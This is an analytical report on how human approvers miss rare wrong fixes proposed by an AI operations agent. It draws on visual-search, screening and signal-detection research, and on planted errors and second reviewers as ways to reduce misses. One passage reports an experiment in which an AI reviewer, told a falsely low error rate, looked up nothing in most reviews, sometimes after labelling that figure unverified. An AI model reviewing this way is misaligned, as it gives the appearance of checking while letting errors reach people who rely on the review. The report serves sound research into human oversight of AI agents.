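The number of wrong fixes that engineers approve in a given period depends on three quantities:

escaped wrong fixes = proposals × prevalence × miss rate

The table applies this to 1,000 proposals. The miss rates come from the volunteers who searched for tools in the 2005 baggage experiment. They are only an illustration, because nobody has measured approvers' miss rates.

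| Prevalence | Wrong fixes in 1,000 proposals | Miss rate | Wrong fixes rejected | Wrong fixes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 465 | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 84 | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |

When the prevalence of wrong fixes falls from 10% to 1%, the miss rate nearly doubles, but the number of wrong fixes that get past approvers falls from 16 to 3 per 1,000 proposed. A company would therefore be safer with the more reliable agent, even though its approvers would miss a larger share of the errors. Even if they approved every fix at 1% prevalence, ten wrong ones would get through, which is still fewer than 16.

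The approver's work becomes less productive as wrong fixes become rarer. At 10% prevalence, the approver catches one wrong fix in about every 12 proposals, and at 1%, one in about every 143. At two minutes per proposal, the review time per catch rises from 24 minutes to nearly five hours.

More wrong fixes get past approvers only if the combined growth in the number of proposals and the miss rate outweighs the fall in prevalence. Between the last two rows of the table, prevalence falls tenfold and the miss rate grows by a factor of about 1.9, so the number of proposals would have to grow more than 5.3-fold (10 ÷ 1.9) for more wrong fixes to get through.

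If the number of proposals stays the same, whether a more reliable agent means fewer escapes depends on how steeply the miss rate climbs as wrong fixes become rarer. On a logarithmic curve like the volunteers', the miss rate rises by a fixed amount, b, with each tenfold fall in prevalence. If p is prevalence and m is the miss rate, escapes per proposal are p × m, and the slope of that product with respect to p is m − b/ln 10. With b at 14 percentage points, escapes fall along with prevalence as long as the miss rate is above about 6%. The volunteers' miss rate was 7% even when half the images contained a tool, so on their curve a more reliable agent always means fewer escapes.

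Escapes could rise instead if the miss rate climbed more steeply as wrong fixes became rarer. Suppose one kind of wrong fix fell from 10 to 1.5 per 1,000 proposals, while its miss rate rose from 8% to 73%, the miss rates for common and the rarest items in Airport Scanner. Escapes would rise slightly, from 0.8 to 1.1 per 1,000 proposals. This example probably exaggerates the danger, because the 8% is an average that includes much more common items. Even so, escapes of the rarest and most harmful errors may not fall as an agent improves.

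Growth in proposals is the more likely cause of a rise in escapes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI coding tools to quadruple the pace of software development. If incidents and proposals also quadrupled, 4,000 proposals at 1% prevalence would produce 12 escapes, still fewer than the original 16. If the company also let the agent handle twice as many kinds of incident, there would be 8,000 proposals and 24 escapes.

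Even 24 is probably too low for an agent with wider permissions, because it would be less familiar with the new kinds of incident and would get more than 1% of them wrong. Each escape could also do more harm. An agent that can only restart programs may waste a few minutes when it is wrong, whereas one that can change databases may destroy data. Three escapes involving databases could easily do more damage than 16 involving restarts, so a company should consider the damage as well as the number of errors.

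### Is it a mistake to miss rare errors?

Checking less can be sensible when errors are rare, as the previous section showed, and so can demanding more evidence before rejecting a fix. Signal detection theory gives a rule for choosing that criterion. Suppose an approver notices that a proposed rollback doesn't mention the database. Some correct rollbacks also leave this out, so the approver has to weigh how much more typical the omission is of wrong rollbacks than of correct ones. That ratio is called the likelihood ratio. The approver should reject the fix when the ratio is greater than β:

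β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The first part of β is the odds that a proposal is correct before the approver examines it. If 1% of proposals are wrong, these odds are 99 to 1. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, β is 99, and the approver should reject a fix only when the evidence is more than 99 times as typical of wrong fixes as of correct ones. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, β falls to 1, and the approver should reject a fix when the evidence is even slightly more typical of wrong fixes.

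To turn β into a miss rate, we also need to know how well the approver can tell correct fixes from wrong ones. For the next table, we assume a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and the standard model, in which the evidence from correct and from wrong fixes follows two normal curves of equal width. If the curve for correct fixes is centered on 0 and the curve for wrong ones on d′, the cutoff lies at d′/2 + ln(β)/d′.

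| Prevalence | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | β | Wrong fixes missed | Correct fixes rejected per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Equal | 9 | 54% | 16 |
| 10% | 10 times | 0.9 | 15% | 155 |
| 1% | Equal | 99 | 90% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 10 times | 9.9 | 56% | 16 |
| 1% | 100 times | 0.99 | 16% | 158 |

If approving a wrong fix does as much harm as rejecting a correct one, an approver who minimizes total harm will miss 54% of wrong fixes when 10% of proposals are wrong, and 90% when 1% are, even with no lapse in attention or ability. Rejecting more proposals would catch a few more wrong fixes, but delaying correct ones would do more harm than those catches would prevent.

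If a miss counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, the best approver misses only 16% of wrong fixes but rejects about 158 correct ones to catch eight or nine wrong ones. Few on-call teams would tolerate that many false alarms, especially at night. Improving sensitivity, for example by listing database changes in the proposal, would reduce both misses and false alarms. If d′ rose from 2 to 3 with the same weighting, the best approver would miss about 7% of wrong fixes and reject 67 correct ones.

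The time lost by approving a wrong fix varies greatly. Suppose that rejecting a correct fix adds 15 minutes to an outage, while approving a useless restart might waste five. At 1% prevalence, β is then 297, so the approver should almost always accept. In the order-service example, a bad rollback could take three days, or 4,320 minutes, to undo. For that fix, β is about 0.34, and the best approver would miss only 6% of the wrong rollbacks but would also reject about a third of the correct ones.

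Asking the agent a question would often be better than rejecting the fix. Asking whether version 42 changed how the service stores orders might take one minute instead of 15. False alarms would then waste much less time, so the approver could raise many more doubts.

It's harder to say whether real reviewers miss too many rare targets. As a rough check, the radiologists' miss and false-alarm rates in the mammogram study imply a β of about 0.6 in the laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and about 1.2 in the clinic, where about 1% did. If each kind of mistake had done the same harm in both settings, the best β would have been 99 times higher in the clinic, but theirs only doubled. By this standard, they were either too reluctant to report cancer in the laboratory or not reluctant enough in the clinic, whereas the usual worry is that reviewers are too reluctant to report rare targets.

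But a miss may have mattered more in the clinic than in the laboratory. A β of 1.2 is the best choice in the clinic if missing a cancer is about 80 times as bad as recalling a healthy patient, and 0.6 is best in the laboratory if a miss is 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Both choices could be reasonable, since nobody in the laboratory was at risk. We can't call a miss rate too high, for radiologists or approvers, without deciding how bad each kind of mistake is.

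The formula also assumes that the approver has already looked at the evidence. It can justify accepting a fix despite a doubt, but it can't justify not reading the release notes. To judge whether skipping them was reasonable, we have to compare the benefits of checking with the time and effort it takes.

### How long should an approver look?

The model by Lijo in the previous section addresses this choice. Besides assuming that the chance of overlooking an error shrinks exponentially with checking time, it makes four further assumptions:

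- Each draft contains at most one error that matters.
- A draft is sound once the reviewer has repaired it.
- The reviewer has some belief about the error rate and picks the checking time that minimizes total expected minutes, including those lost later to missed errors.
- The reviewer always checks for the chosen time, even after finding an error.

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average (κ), and checking is worthwhile only when the AI's error rate is above about 0.85% (q†). Above that threshold, each tenfold fall in the error rate shortens the best checking time by about 11.5 minutes (2.3κ). The shorter checks miss a larger share of the errors, which exactly cancels the AI's improvement, so 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. That share falls only once the AI's error rate drops below the threshold.

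Lijo's model gives a less hopeful forecast than the laboratory miss rates. With the volunteers' miss rates, a fall in prevalence from 10% to 1% cuts escapes from 16 to 3 per 1,000. In Lijo's model, escapes stay at 8.5 per 1,000, so quadrupling the number of proposals quadruples the escapes. As targets became rarer, the volunteers' miss rate rose far less than would be optimal in the model, perhaps because they weren't weighing their time against the consequences of a miss. Engineers in an outage do have to weigh the two, and nobody knows which forecast would describe them better.

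Both results assume that the reviewer knows the true error rate. Lijo also calculates what happens when a reviewer believes that errors are m times rarer than they are. If even the mistaken belief is above the threshold, the number of escapes grows by a factor of m and the average loss per draft is

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

In the example, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of visible working time per draft. But ten times as many errors escape, and once the time lost to them is included, the reviewer loses 33.5 minutes per draft. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes. When the error rate is uncertain, overestimating it therefore wastes much less time than underestimating it.

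An approver who knows only an agent's average error rate could check familiar faults too much and new ones too little. In the invented mix of faults above, the average was 4.9%. With Lijo's figures, relying on that average would waste about 4 minutes on each familiar fault and lose about 25 minutes on each new one. A team could avoid both mistakes by tracking error rates separately for each kind of fault.

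Collecting that evidence takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the threshold q†, a team needs about 3/q† careful checks in a row without finding an error, or 352 in this example. The Amazon team with 14 tickets a week would need 25 weeks. If a tenth of its proposals were rollbacks, checking 352 rollbacks would take almost five years.

Outages differ from drafts in ways that the model leaves out. It has no false alarms, but rejecting a correct fix is one of an approver's main risks. It also counts a minute of checking as one minute lost, which understates the harm of delay during an outage. If each minute of checking does as much harm as losing ten ordinary minutes, the threshold rises tenfold, to 8.5%. By this reasoning, an approver should accept urgent fixes without checking them even if one in twelve is wrong, unless a miss would do far more harm than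 losing the ten hours in Lijo's example. This is an inference from a simplified model, but it shows how strongly the right amount of checking depends on the harm done by delays and misses.

The exact results depend on the assumptions too. If the reviewer stops at the first error found, the share that gets through is no longer constant but rises slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60% when 30% of drafts contain an error to 0.84% when 2% do. If the chance of finding an error follows a different curve, checking time no longer falls by the same amount with each tenfold improvement. Whatever the curve, a reviewer who trusts the AI too much never checks more or catches more errors than one who knows the true error rate.

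Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, which was told to count each lookup of a figure as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more when errors were more common, as the model predicts, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either all nine figures or none.

All the extra errors that got through when Lijo understated the error rate (see the previous section) did so because the reviewer didn't check. The reviewer was told the rate was 3% when it was 30%, and it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. Whenever it did look up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Warning the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

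The experiment used a single AI model whose instructions stated the costs, and Lijo states that its results are not direct evidence about people. The experiment also can't show whether rare errors are easier to miss. In the part where the reviewer knew the true error rate, none of the drafts at the 2% rate contained an error, and only one at the 5% rate did.

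## Do reviewers miss less when they are shown more known errors?

In most experiments, people missed fewer rare targets when researchers mixed in extra cases with known targets. They often raised more false alarms, and they didn't improve on kinds of target missing from the extra cases. Nobody appears to have tried this with engineers who approve AI-proposed fixes.

Researchers call such an inserted case a probe trial and usually follow it with feedback. Organizations often use probes to score their staff, but scoring people does not by itself catch errors. For approvers, the important question is whether probes change the miss rate on real cases.

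### Bursts of common targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that made people find more of the rare targets was interrupting the search with short bursts of images in which targets were common and each answer got feedback.

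*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment in which participants practiced on 300 simulated luggage X-rays, half of which contained a weapon. They then searched 1,000 images at 2% prevalence without feedback. Among these, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images at 50% prevalence, with feedback. Participants did as well on the 2% images as in the bursts, so the usual rise in misses at low prevalence did not occur.

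But false alarms rose, and sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same. The bursts made people accept weaker evidence of a weapon without making them better at recognizing one. That is a poor trade when targets are rare, because in 1,000 images at 2% prevalence, lowering the miss rate by one percentage point finds 0.2 more weapons on average, while raising the false alarm rate by one point stops almost ten more harmless bags. The bursts also added 400 images to the 1,000 real ones.

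Two later studies used bursts with the cytologists and the new airport officers from the second section. In both, people remained more willing to report a target in the low-prevalence images that followed a burst, and their sensitivity improved. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the officers still detected threats better in a fifth set of bags, where threats were rare again. Practice could explain part of this improvement, as it could for the fourth set.

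The effect of a burst of known errors seems to fade over a few dozen trials. A baggage screener gets through that many bags in minutes, while an approver with 20 proposals a week would take a week or two. Nobody knows whether the effect fades with the number of cases or with time. If it fades with time, a burst on Monday might not help an approver catch an error on Thursday.

### Fictitious weapons at airports

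Airports have inserted known targets into real work for years. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the weapon, the system reveals that it was fictitious. Many countries require airports to use TIP, and a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard may have to take remedial training.

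Evidence that TIP helps screeners find real weapons is thin. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research by Catchpole and colleagues in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted TIP, compared with airports that hadn't. Screeners also said TIP made the work more engaging. But early adopters may also differ in training or staffing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inserted weapons. TIP performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how large the benefit is or which settings work best.

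The inserted images can also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to rate TIP images for visual artifacts and implausible scenes, both of which could make the system less effective. A screener who learns to spot the artifacts could get a high TIP score without getting better at finding weapons.

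### Spreading probes through the work

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports four controlled experiments on inserted targets. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. Each completed a control block of 250 displays at 10% prevalence, without feedback, and another block of 250 similar displays plus 50 extra ones with feedback. About half the students saw the extra displays in a single burst at 50% prevalence. The others saw them scattered through the block, and every one contained a T. After each extra display that contained a T, a red circle marked the T's position for three seconds.

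Students found more of the real targets with either method, and neither was clearly better. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition and didn't rise measurably. Students also spent about 8% longer on real displays before answering "absent", which suggests a more thorough search.

The second experiment tested whether the benefit spreads to other targets. This time 160 students looked for two targets at once, a T among Ls and an O among Qs, each at 10% prevalence. The researchers varied how many of the 50 probes contained each letter. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more the students improved at finding it. When all the probes contained one letter, students got no better at finding the other.

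This is a serious limit because students again took longer before answering "absent" and apparently spent the extra time looking for the kind of target they had learned to expect from the probes.

In the third experiment, the researchers used larger displays and tracked 32 students' eye movements. One letter appeared in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. With probes, students found 75.6% of the real targets, up from 68.0%, so probes prevented about a quarter of the misses. Students looked first at items that resembled the frequently probed letter, such as Ls when most probes contained a T, but they didn't inspect more items before giving up. They missed a target without ever looking at it in 12.5% of the displays that had one, down from 17.8%. How often they looked at a target and rejected it didn't clearly change.

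So probes helped these students mainly by guiding where they looked. An approver reads a proposal rather than scanning it for shapes, but planted errors could guide an approver's attention in a similar way. After seeing several planted rollbacks that lose data, an approver might check the database section of the release notes first and pay less attention to whether the rollback targets the right service.

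The fourth experiment compared probes with and without feedback in 81 students. Overall, hits rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, and the rise didn't depend measurably on feedback. The researchers conclude that probes work mainly by making a target seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because students who got none missed about 30% of the probes, and a missed probe can't make targets seem more common. Only the frequently probed letter benefited without feedback, while there was weak evidence of a small improvement for the other letter when students received it.

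Students in the feedback group also found more targets overall, 75.1% compared with 68.0%. That difference is hard to interpret because it includes the control block, in which nobody got feedback. The feedback group may have contained better searchers, or the effect of feedback may have carried over into the control block for students who did the probe block first.

### Changing which cases get feedback

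*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* describes a setting closer to ordinary paid work. The researchers ran contests on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for small cash prizes. Contestants had to spot blasts, a cancerous type of white blood cell.

A third of the images had known answers, and participants got feedback on them. They got none on the rest, which stood in for the unlabeled images that a client would want classified. Blasts always made up 20% of these "real" images, but they made up either 20% or 50% of the images with feedback. In the 50% condition, about 30% of all the images contained a blast. Participants couldn't tell the two kinds of image apart until after they had answered. The researchers also varied how people answered. Some chose yes or no, while others used a slider to give the probability of a blast. Each of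 the 290 participants was in only one of the four conditions.

When 20% of the feedback images contained blasts, individuals using either answer format missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the real images and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the other cells. When half the feedback images contained blasts, individuals missed fewer blasts in the real images but raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer.

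It's uncertain whether expectations or prizes caused the change. In the yes/no contests, people won money only for accuracy on the feedback images. By the rule in the previous section, someone maximizing accuracy should require a likelihood ratio of 4 to report a blast at 20% prevalence, but only 1 at 50%. Since participants couldn't tell which images counted, leaning towards "blast" on every image was a sensible way to win. Either way, the experiment shows that an organization can change how people judge real cases without changing the cases themselves.

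### Why a majority vote can make misses worse

The same study examined whether pooling several people's answers removes the low-prevalence effect. It used earlier data in which students classified cells without feedback, knowing what share were blasts. At 10% prevalence, individuals missed 51.1% of blasts on average, and a majority vote of seven people missed more.

If each person independently misses a target with probability m, a majority of three misses it with probability

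m³ + 3m²(1 − m)

A majority vote has a lower miss rate than one person only if the individual miss rate, m, is below one half. With seven voters, an individual miss rate of 30% would give a majority miss rate of about 13%, but an individual rate of 51.1% would give a slightly higher majority rate, about 52%. In practice, people tend to miss the same difficult images, so votes help less than this calculation suggests.

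A yes-or-no vote loses information that probabilities keep. Three people who each put the chance of a blast at 40% would all vote no, although their estimates together raise substantial doubt. In the contests where blasts made up 20% of the feedback, groups of nine missed 28% of blasts when they voted yes or no, and a much smaller share when the researchers averaged their probabilities.

The researchers then corrected the probabilities using the images with known answers. If s is the stated probability and t the corrected one, the correction is

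ln(t / (1 − t)) = a ln(s / (1 − s)) + b

where a stretches or shrinks the differences between answers and b moves them all up or down. Correcting only each individual's answers raised the individual miss rate to about 58%. One likely reason is that a person who correctly allows for blasts being rare will seldom see enough in one image to put the chance above 50%.

The averages of these corrected answers were still too low. When a group's average put the probability of a blast between about 29% and 43%, the image showed a blast roughly 75% of the time. If a is 1, b must be about 1.7 to turn an average answer of 36% into 75%. After the researchers corrected the group averages as well, the groups missed only about 9% of blasts and raised false alarms on about 3% of other cells. The researchers also trained image-recognition models on the various labels. Models trained on the yes/no labels from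 the 20% condition missed 24% of blasts, so most of the groups' tendency to miss blasts carried over to the models.

A company could use this idea even with one approver per fix. It could ask the approver for the chance that a fix is wrong and set the threshold for rejection itself. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the approver should reject any fix with more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being wrong. An engineer who thinks "it's probably fine" might approve a fix despite a 20% chance that it is wrong. This proposal is an inference, and people may be poor at stating small probabilities. The company would need planted errors, or careful records of past ones, to correct their answers.

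### Telling people that they miss too much

Feedback can change the criterion even when it is false. *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) starts from the idea that people try to make equal numbers of misses and false alarms. Suppose someone searches 1,000 images at 2% prevalence and raises false alarms on 1% of the images without a target, or about ten. If they also miss ten targets, they will have missed half of the 20 present. At 50% prevalence, ten misses would be only 2% of the 500 targets. Exaggerating the number of misses in the feedback might therefore get people to report targets more readily.

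In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota tested this with mammograms. Sixty people without medical training each searched 500 images, 4% of which contained a cancer. After every block, one group read that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they themselves were missing about 40%. A second group read that their own miss rate was about 16.5%, and a third group got no feedback. The figures were unrelated to people's actual performance.

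People who received the bad news missed fewer cancers than the other groups but raised more false alarms, with no clear change in sensitivity. They took longer to decide that an image showed no cancer, yet reported putting in less effort than the others. Good news made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues exaggerated people's misses and false alarms, hoping to reduce both. Misses didn't fall measurably, and false alarms still rose.

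The remaining experiments tested motivation instead. Participants who signed a pledge to search as well as they could missed fewer Ts among Ls, and their sensitivity improved. They had also read a statement about the importance of finding rare targets, so the improvement may not have come from signing. The same procedure made no difference with mammograms. In the last experiment, participants read either a neutral passage about breast screening or one that stressed the harm of wrong diagnoses and urged them to do their best because the research might help save lives. Those who read the second passage missed fewer cancers, with no detectable rise in false alarms.

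Each of these groups had only 20 people, so the last result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The participants were also volunteers who weren't responsible for any patients. An engineer who has spent a night recovering lost orders probably doesn't need to be reminded that a bad rollback does harm.

An employer shouldn't copy the false feedback. It mainly shifts the criterion, and engineers who discovered the deception would have reason to doubt the company's real incident reports. Planted errors make false feedback unnecessary because they show reviewers what they actually miss.

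### When extra targets didn't help enough

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether a screening service would do better to replace its second reader with probes. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. The researchers simulated this protocol with students and compared it with one in which only one person searched each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. These probes raised prevalence from 4% to 44% and came with feedback. In both protocols, further reviewers checked some or all of the reported targets.

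The researchers told participants about the extra targets and their purpose, because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists. Participants still became more willing to report a target. This is encouraging for companies that want to tell their engineers about planted errors.

In the first experiment, participants looked for a faint T against visual noise. The extra targets probably raised hits, and there was weak evidence that sensitivity improved. The second used fuzzy disks as simulated tumors, which were harder to tell from the background. Hits probably rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity didn't improve. The researchers decided they couldn't recommend a clinical trial.

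This is weaker evidence against probes than it may seem. The study compared probes with adding a second reader, not with one person working without probes. It would be useful if one reader with probes could nearly match two readers. The two protocols also used different rules to combine reviewers' answers, so the probes may not have caused the whole rise in false alarms. Only 14 people did the initial searches.

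The table compares four of the experiments. The third column gives the prevalence across real and inserted cases together.

| Experiment | Real prevalence | Prevalence with inserted cases | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts of luggage images (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues) | 2% | 16% | Fell to the same level as in the bursts | Rose |
| A T among Ls, scattered probes (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*) | 10% | 25% | Fell | No clear change |
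| Fuzzy disks (*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*) | 4% | 44% | Probably fell, compared with two readers | Nearly tripled, compared with two readers |
| Blood cells, balanced feedback (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*) | 20% | 30% | Fell | Rose |

False alarms stayed flat only in the experiment where people almost never mistook anything else for a target. Based on the published rates, sensitivity (d′) was at least 2.5 for students looking for Ts and Os, but only about 1.5 for people classifying blood cells. People can look harder for a target that is unmistakable once seen without reporting more harmless items, but when the two look alike, becoming more willing to report targets also makes people more willing to report harmless items.

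Wrong fixes probably resemble the blood cells more than the letters. A rollback that loses orders may differ from one that doesn't by a single line in the release notes. An engineer who has just missed a planted error may become suspicious of both. A company that plants errors should therefore expect its engineers to reject more correct fixes, at least until they get better at telling correct fixes from wrong ones.

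Simulated phishing is the most familiar use of planted errors in office work, and its results are discouraging. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organization through ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Employees trained when they fell for a simulated attack did barely better on later ones than untrained employees. Most people spent very little time on the training material. In a 15-month trial at another large company, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, found that such training could even make employees more likely to fall for an attack.

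These trials tested the lesson that follows a planted error more than the error itself. The untrained employees in the healthcare trial received simulated attacks too, so the comparison can't show whether the attacks kept everyone more alert. About one simulated attack a month is also very few for someone who gets hundreds of emails in that time. The trials do suggest that a page of advice after a missed error is unlikely to help much if people can close it and return to work.

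### Planting wrong fixes among an agent's proposals

All of what follows about approvers is inference. Suppose that a team reviews N proposals a week, that a share p of them is wrong, and that the team wants a share t of everything it reviews to be wrong. It must plant

x = N(t − p) / (1 − t)

wrong fixes a week. With 20 proposals a week and 1% of them wrong, reaching 10% takes 20 × 0.09 / 0.9, or two planted fixes a week.

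The next table shows what the team might gain from planted fixes if each takes two minutes to review. The miss rates come from the volunteers in the 2005 baggage experiment, except those in the 5% and 20% rows, which are estimated from a logarithmic curve between the measured points. The team would receive about 10.4 real wrong fixes a year.

| Share of reviewed fixes that are wrong | Planted fixes per week | Extra review time per year | Miss rate | Real wrong fixes approved per year |
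|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 30% | 3.1 |
| 5% | 0.8 | 1.5 hours | 20% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 2 | 3.5 hours | 16% | 1.7 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 8 hours | 12% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 19.6 | 34 hours | 7% | 0.7 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few planted fixes. Two a week would prevent about 1.5 misses a year, or one for every 71 planted fixes. Planting enough to reach 50% would prevent about one more miss a year but would double the number of proposals engineers have to read.

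Reading the planted fixes takes only three and a half hours a year, but the false alarms they cause could do more harm. The team receives about 1,030 correct fixes a year, so each percentage point added to the false alarm rate means about ten more rejections of correct fixes. If each rejection prolongs an outage by 15 minutes, that adds about 154 minutes of downtime a year. With one extra point of false alarms, planting two fixes a week is worthwhile only if an average miss does more harm than about 106 minutes of downtime. The harm from a useless restart is far below that threshold, and the harm from the order-service rollback is well above it.

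The table's figures also depend on planted fixes resembling the real wrong ones, and the experiment with Ts and Os shows how much this resemblance matters. To protect the order service, the team would have to plant rollbacks to a version from before a change in how the software stores data, not just useless restarts. At two planted fixes a week, if the team planted ten kinds of error, each would appear only about once every five weeks. The team would do better to concentrate on the few kinds that could do lasting damage.

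The best planted fixes are probably proposals from the team's own history that looked reasonable but turned out to be wrong. Invented ones may contain giveaways, as TIP images do. If planted proposals always cite an alert that no monitoring screen shows, engineers will soon learn to check for the alert instead of the error.

A planted fix must also never run. At Google, a separate control program already stands between the agent and the live service, and a company with a similar arrangement could make the Approve button on a planted fix show the feedback instead of sending a request. Generating planted fixes on a system with no access to live services would be safer still, because a software bug then couldn't run one. The feedback has to appear immediately, whether the engineer approves or rejects the fix. Otherwise, an engineer who has just "approved" a rollback might tell colleagues that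 it is under way, and they might act on that.

Deciding when to plant a fix is harder. A fictitious gun delays one passenger's bag for a few seconds, but a planted fix in the middle of an outage could delay the real repair by two minutes. For a service that can be down for only 13 minutes a quarter, that is about 15% of the allowance. If fixes were planted only during minor incidents or in drills to avoid this delay, engineers would learn that proposals during serious outages are never planted, and could go on expecting them to be correct.

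A short drill at the start of each on-call week may be the best compromise. Engineers would review ten simulated proposals, five of them wrong, and get immediate feedback on each. This would take about 20 minutes and work much like a burst. In the burst experiments, people remained more willing to report targets afterwards, even without feedback, and the students in the catch-trial study responded to extra targets they knew were artificial. Neither result shows that the effect would carry over from a calm drill to an outage at 02:10.

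Approvers also see how the real fixes turn out, and nearly all of them work. In the experiments with bursts and probes, volunteers got feedback only on the inserted cases, and Caruso and colleagues suggest that they therefore used those cases to judge how common targets were in general. Approvers would see two planted fixes a week but also about 20 real ones that worked, so errors might still seem rare to them and the gain could well be smaller than the table suggests.

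Finally, planted fixes would give a company its first estimate of how many wrong fixes its approvers miss, but only for the team as a whole. If the true miss rate were 30%, 104 planted fixes a year would estimate it with a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. If eight engineers took turns on call, each would see only 13 of those fixes, and the standard error of an individual score would be nearly 13 points. Ranking engineers on these scores would mostly reward luck. It would also encourage them to reject any fix they doubted, because scores based only on planted errors don't penalize rejecting correct fixes.

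## Do slower review, second reviewers, rewards or new instructions reduce misses?

Most attempts to make people search more carefully for rare targets have failed. A second reviewer usually helps if either person's objection is enough to stop a case, but this doubles the work and can nearly double the false alarms. Bigger rewards for finding rare targets help somewhat. A new instruction removed the low-prevalence effect in one set of experiments, but the effect came back once people had to answer yes or no.

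Researchers have tried two remedies on people who approve an AI agent's actions. In both experiments, bad actions were too common to test the low-prevalence effect.

### Making people look for longer

Forcing people to search for longer didn't reduce misses when the search was difficult, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In easy searches, a delay can at least prevent hasty "absent" answers. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tested longer searches in 2007, in the same set of seven experiments as the bursts of common targets, because stopping too soon may be why people miss rare targets.

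*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) split a search into two stages. Half of the items appeared first and the rest a second later, either in a separate area or mixed in with the first half. Neither arrangement helped people find more of the rare targets.

Drew and Williams, and later Peltier and Becker, used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at yet. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that people didn't search more thoroughly and that the low-prevalence effect was as large as before. Perhaps someone who has already decided that nothing is there sees no reason to check the remaining areas. Searching more of the image also can't help someone who looks at the target and rejects it.

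In a study by Miyazaki, which the same article cites, people found more targets when a camera recorded them, but the gap in detection rates between rare and common targets remained. Recording would still help an employer because people would miss fewer targets, even if the low-prevalence effect persisted.

Rest breaks are unlikely to remove the effect either. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, describe another of the 2007 experiments, in which people rated their own alertness during 1,700 trials and also took an objective test of it. Their ratings fell, but their test results didn't. (These were volunteers in a laboratory, not engineers whom an alert had just woken.)

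Wolfe and colleagues also tried adding a common target to the search for a rare one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but putting a water bottle in 44% of images didn't help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. This fits the results from Airport Scanner and from the probes with Ts and Os.

A compulsory wait before the Approve button works would probably not help approvers much either, and each thirty-second wait would use about 4% of the downtime that 99.99% availability allows in a quarter. Highlighting the parts of a proposal that the approver hasn't opened might also fail, because it resembles the eye-tracking feedback. Both predictions are inferences from image search.

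### Two reviewers and the rule for disagreements

When two people review the same fix, the company needs a rule for what happens if they disagree. Suppose both are like the suspicious approver in the first section, who missed 3 of 10 wrong fixes and rejected 20 of 990 correct ones, and suppose that their mistakes are independent. If either of them can stop a fix, a wrong one gets through only when both miss it:

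0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

The miss rate falls from 30% to 9%, but false alarms nearly double because either person's false alarm now stops a correct fix. The table compares this rule with three others for 1,000 proposals, ten of which are wrong.

| When the fix is rejected | Wrong fixes approved | Miss rate | Correct fixes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver objects, working alone | 3.0 | 30% | 20 |
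| Either of two approvers objects | 0.9 | 9% | 40 |
| Both of two approvers object | 5.1 | 51% | 0.4 |
| Two of three object (the third reviews only disagreements) | 2.2 | 22% | 1.2 |

The last rule, a majority vote as in Victoria's breast screening, removes nearly all the false alarms but only about a quarter of the misses. As the previous section showed, a majority can even miss more than a single reviewer does. A company that adds a second approver to catch wrong fixes should therefore let either approver stop a fix.

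At two minutes per proposal, the second review takes 33 hours per 1,000 proposals and prevents about two misses. If each of the 20 extra false alarms prolongs an outage by 15 minutes, the company also loses five hours of service. Preventing each miss then takes about 16 hours of reviewing and 2.4 hours of downtime. A second review is therefore worthwhile only if a miss would be very harmful.

### Why two people miss the same thing

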